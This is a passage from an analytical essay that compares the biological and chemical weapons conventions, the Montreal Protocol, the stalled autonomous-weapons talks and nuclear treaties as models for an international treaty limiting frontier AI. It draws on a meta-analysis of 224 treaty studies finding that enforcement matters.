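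The convention did establish a norm, and no government now openly defends having biological weapons. Its wording has also aged well because it bans all germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, rather than a fixed list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that none of the main biosecurity treaties mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally apply such treaties to new technologies. An AI treaty could copy this approach to avoid revising a numerical limit every year, but its inspectors would have to judge what a developer intended.

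### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A working group in Geneva began work on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, and the convention entered into force in 1997. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which totaled more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline.

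Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Russia repeatedly protected it in the Security Council. In February 2026, more than a year after the Syrian government fell, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still asking for help to destroy leftover weapons.

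Inspectors can measure stocks of sarin to check for chemical weapons, because sarin has almost no civilian use. Measuring stocks is less useful for chlorine, which cities need to treat their water. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no one used this power in its first 25 years. Governments may have feared making a false accusation or facing an inspection in return.

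The Chemical Weapons Convention has done much better than the Biological Weapons Convention, and inspection is an obvious reason. It also helped that gas was losing its value to well-equipped armies, whose soldiers had masks and protective suits.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol made countries give up a profitable technology, though not a weapon. The UN's environment agency began talks on protecting the ozone layer in 1982, and the protocol entered into force in 1989. It first required a 50% cut in five CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and a freeze on three related chemicals. Governments later tightened it, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by more than 99%. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified (Banerjee, 2025, *World Ozone Day*).

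Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that refused to sign could not import the controlled chemicals, and a fund had paid out more than $4 billion by 2023 to help developing countries switch to alternatives, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026). China was among the largest recipients. Someone still cheated, and emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012. Scientists who sampled the air traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, but air sampling cannot detect a secretly trained AI model.

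Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, says the phase-out succeeded largely because the large CFC producers could profit from selling the replacements, which made the treaty a "best-case scenario" for them. The phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry growers used to clean soil, took much longer because farmers had fewer good alternatives and kept asking for exemptions. The same treaty and penalties therefore worked much better for the product that was easier to replace.

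Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty could lower its compute threshold the same way, though the United States and China would hardly accept being outvoted.

### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly since the first informal meeting in 2014. A formal group of experts began work in 2017, and governments endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. A review conference in 2021 failed to start treaty negotiations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement.

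*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that American and Russian opposition was putting agreement on autonomous weapons in doubt. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts still settled on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate one.

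The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook, and most members supported a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was scaled back. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

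At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) calls the result the opening of formal negotiations, which seems to overstate it, and names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles.

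Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Even if each member independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, at least one would object about 72% of the time. In these talks, the objectors included countries developing the weapons.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 landmine treaty. Russia, China and the United States never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia.

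The voting rule explains how the talks stalled, but the underlying reason is probably that these weapons are becoming more useful to armies. Armies want drones that keep working after an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same drone can wait for a human decision or attack without one, depending on its software.

### Where a limit on AI would fit

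The table compares these cases with a treaty limiting frontier AI. The times run from the first serious proposal or talks to entry into force.

| Case | Military value | Can inspectors count it? | Substitutes | Inspection | Enforcement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | Very high | Yes, by weight of material | An ally's protection, for some | Yes | Referral to the Security Council, sanctions | 12 years |
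| Biological weapons | Low to Nixon, high to Soviet leaders | No | Nuclear weapons, for a few | None | Complaint to the Security Council | 7 years |
| Chemical weapons | Falling | Stockpiles yes, everyday chemicals no | Other weapons | Yes | Loss of voting rights, trade limits | 17 years |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Low | Yes, through production and trade | Good for CFCs, poorer for methyl bromide | National reports and air samples | Trade ban on outsiders | 7 years |
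| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Hardly | Remote control, which enemies can jam | None agreed | None agreed | No treaty after 12 years |
| Frontier AI | High and rising | Chips yes, copied models no | Narrow AI, for some uses | Plausible at large sites | Could include sanctions and denial of chips | Talks not begun |

Inspectors can count the chips needed to train frontier AI, as they count the uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Once trained, a model is more like a biological weapon, because someone can copy and hide it.

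AI also has a commercial value that none of the weapons had. CFC makers were willing to sell a different chemical, but an AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts has no obvious alternative product that would use them equally well. The chip supply would most help enforcement, because treaty members could refuse to supply chips to non-members, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to supply CFCs to countries outside it.

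Even at the pace of the two fastest treaties, a limit negotiated from 2027 would not take effect until 2034, several years after the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence.

### What 224 studies found

Five famous treaties are a small sample and may not be typical. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea showed no measurable effect on average.

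Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the research, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Systems for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. Treaties with fewer negotiating countries also tended to do better, perhaps because each extra country asks for another concession. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement.

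No one seems to have published a reply to the paper, but it has clear limits. The studies measured very different things, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that cuts pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, scores 4, while one that cuts it by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points, scores only 1.5. The score shows how confident researchers can be that a treaty had an effect, but it is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

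The finding on enforcement may also partly reverse cause and effect. Governments may accept harsh penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, which is the same problem as with NPT membership. The study's earlier plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines, although naming and shaming is much weaker than a trade ban.

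An average can hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty with worldwide membership. Inspections are still useful, because governments need evidence before they can punish anyone. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that help keep an arms agreement viable: the ability to detect a serious violation, detection in time, and the response. The synthesis is still a strong warning against an AI treaty that requires reports and inspections but has no penalties. Its findings favour a small agreement with sanctions over another worldwide declaration.

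### Did rivals give up anything they valued?

Supporters of an AI treaty can read this history as proof that enemies limit weapons they fear. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT during the Cold War. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, 2,692 in all, and to let each other's inspectors watch. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

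Sceptics reply that governments gave up only weapons that had little value or that they could replace. The five nuclear powers kept their bombs under the NPT, and many of the countries that agreed not to build them had a powerful ally. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. When leaders valued a banned weapon, as they did in the Soviet Union and later in Syria, they cheated. The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals but can still destroy each other.

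The sceptics' reading fits more of the cases, especially the failure so far on autonomous weapons and the contrast between CFCs and methyl bromide. But it treats a technology's value as more fixed than it is. The United States evidently still saw some value in chemical weapons in 1987, when it started producing them again. The end of the Cold War lowered their value, and in 1993 the United States signed a treaty to destroy them all.

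Rules can also lead companies to develop substitutes. The chemical company DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC replacements in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as it became likely again. A credible limit on general AI might similarly push companies to develop better narrow systems. The sceptics would still be right about any military use that required the forbidden systems.

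Fear of a technology has been most effective in securing treaties when both rivals felt it and neither expected to gain much by cheating. American and Chinese leaders don't yet seem to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. A serious accident could change that, but diplomats can't rely on one happening.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as evidence that a ban on superintelligence is possible, and Belfield wants an agency modelled on the IAEA. Nuclear technology and advanced AI could both kill enormous numbers of people, and both depend on expensive facilities with few suppliers. These are good reasons to copy parts of the nuclear system, such as its export controls and registers of material.

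A bomb always needs roughly the same amount of uranium, but the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, the 25 kilograms that inspectors look for would shrink to less than one kilogram after three years. Inspectors can also tell power-station fuel, usually enriched to 3–5%, from weapons uranium, typically enriched to roughly 90%, but they have no such measurement for AI models.

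A cap on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders first, whereas the NPT stops latecomers from getting nuclear weapons and leaves the leading powers' arsenals alone. The American–Russian treaties on long-range weapons are a closer match. The last of them, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. If one side had secretly kept another 100, the other could still have destroyed it, so inspectors did not have to catch every violation. On Miotti's premises, inspectors of an AI treaty would have to find every hidden project.
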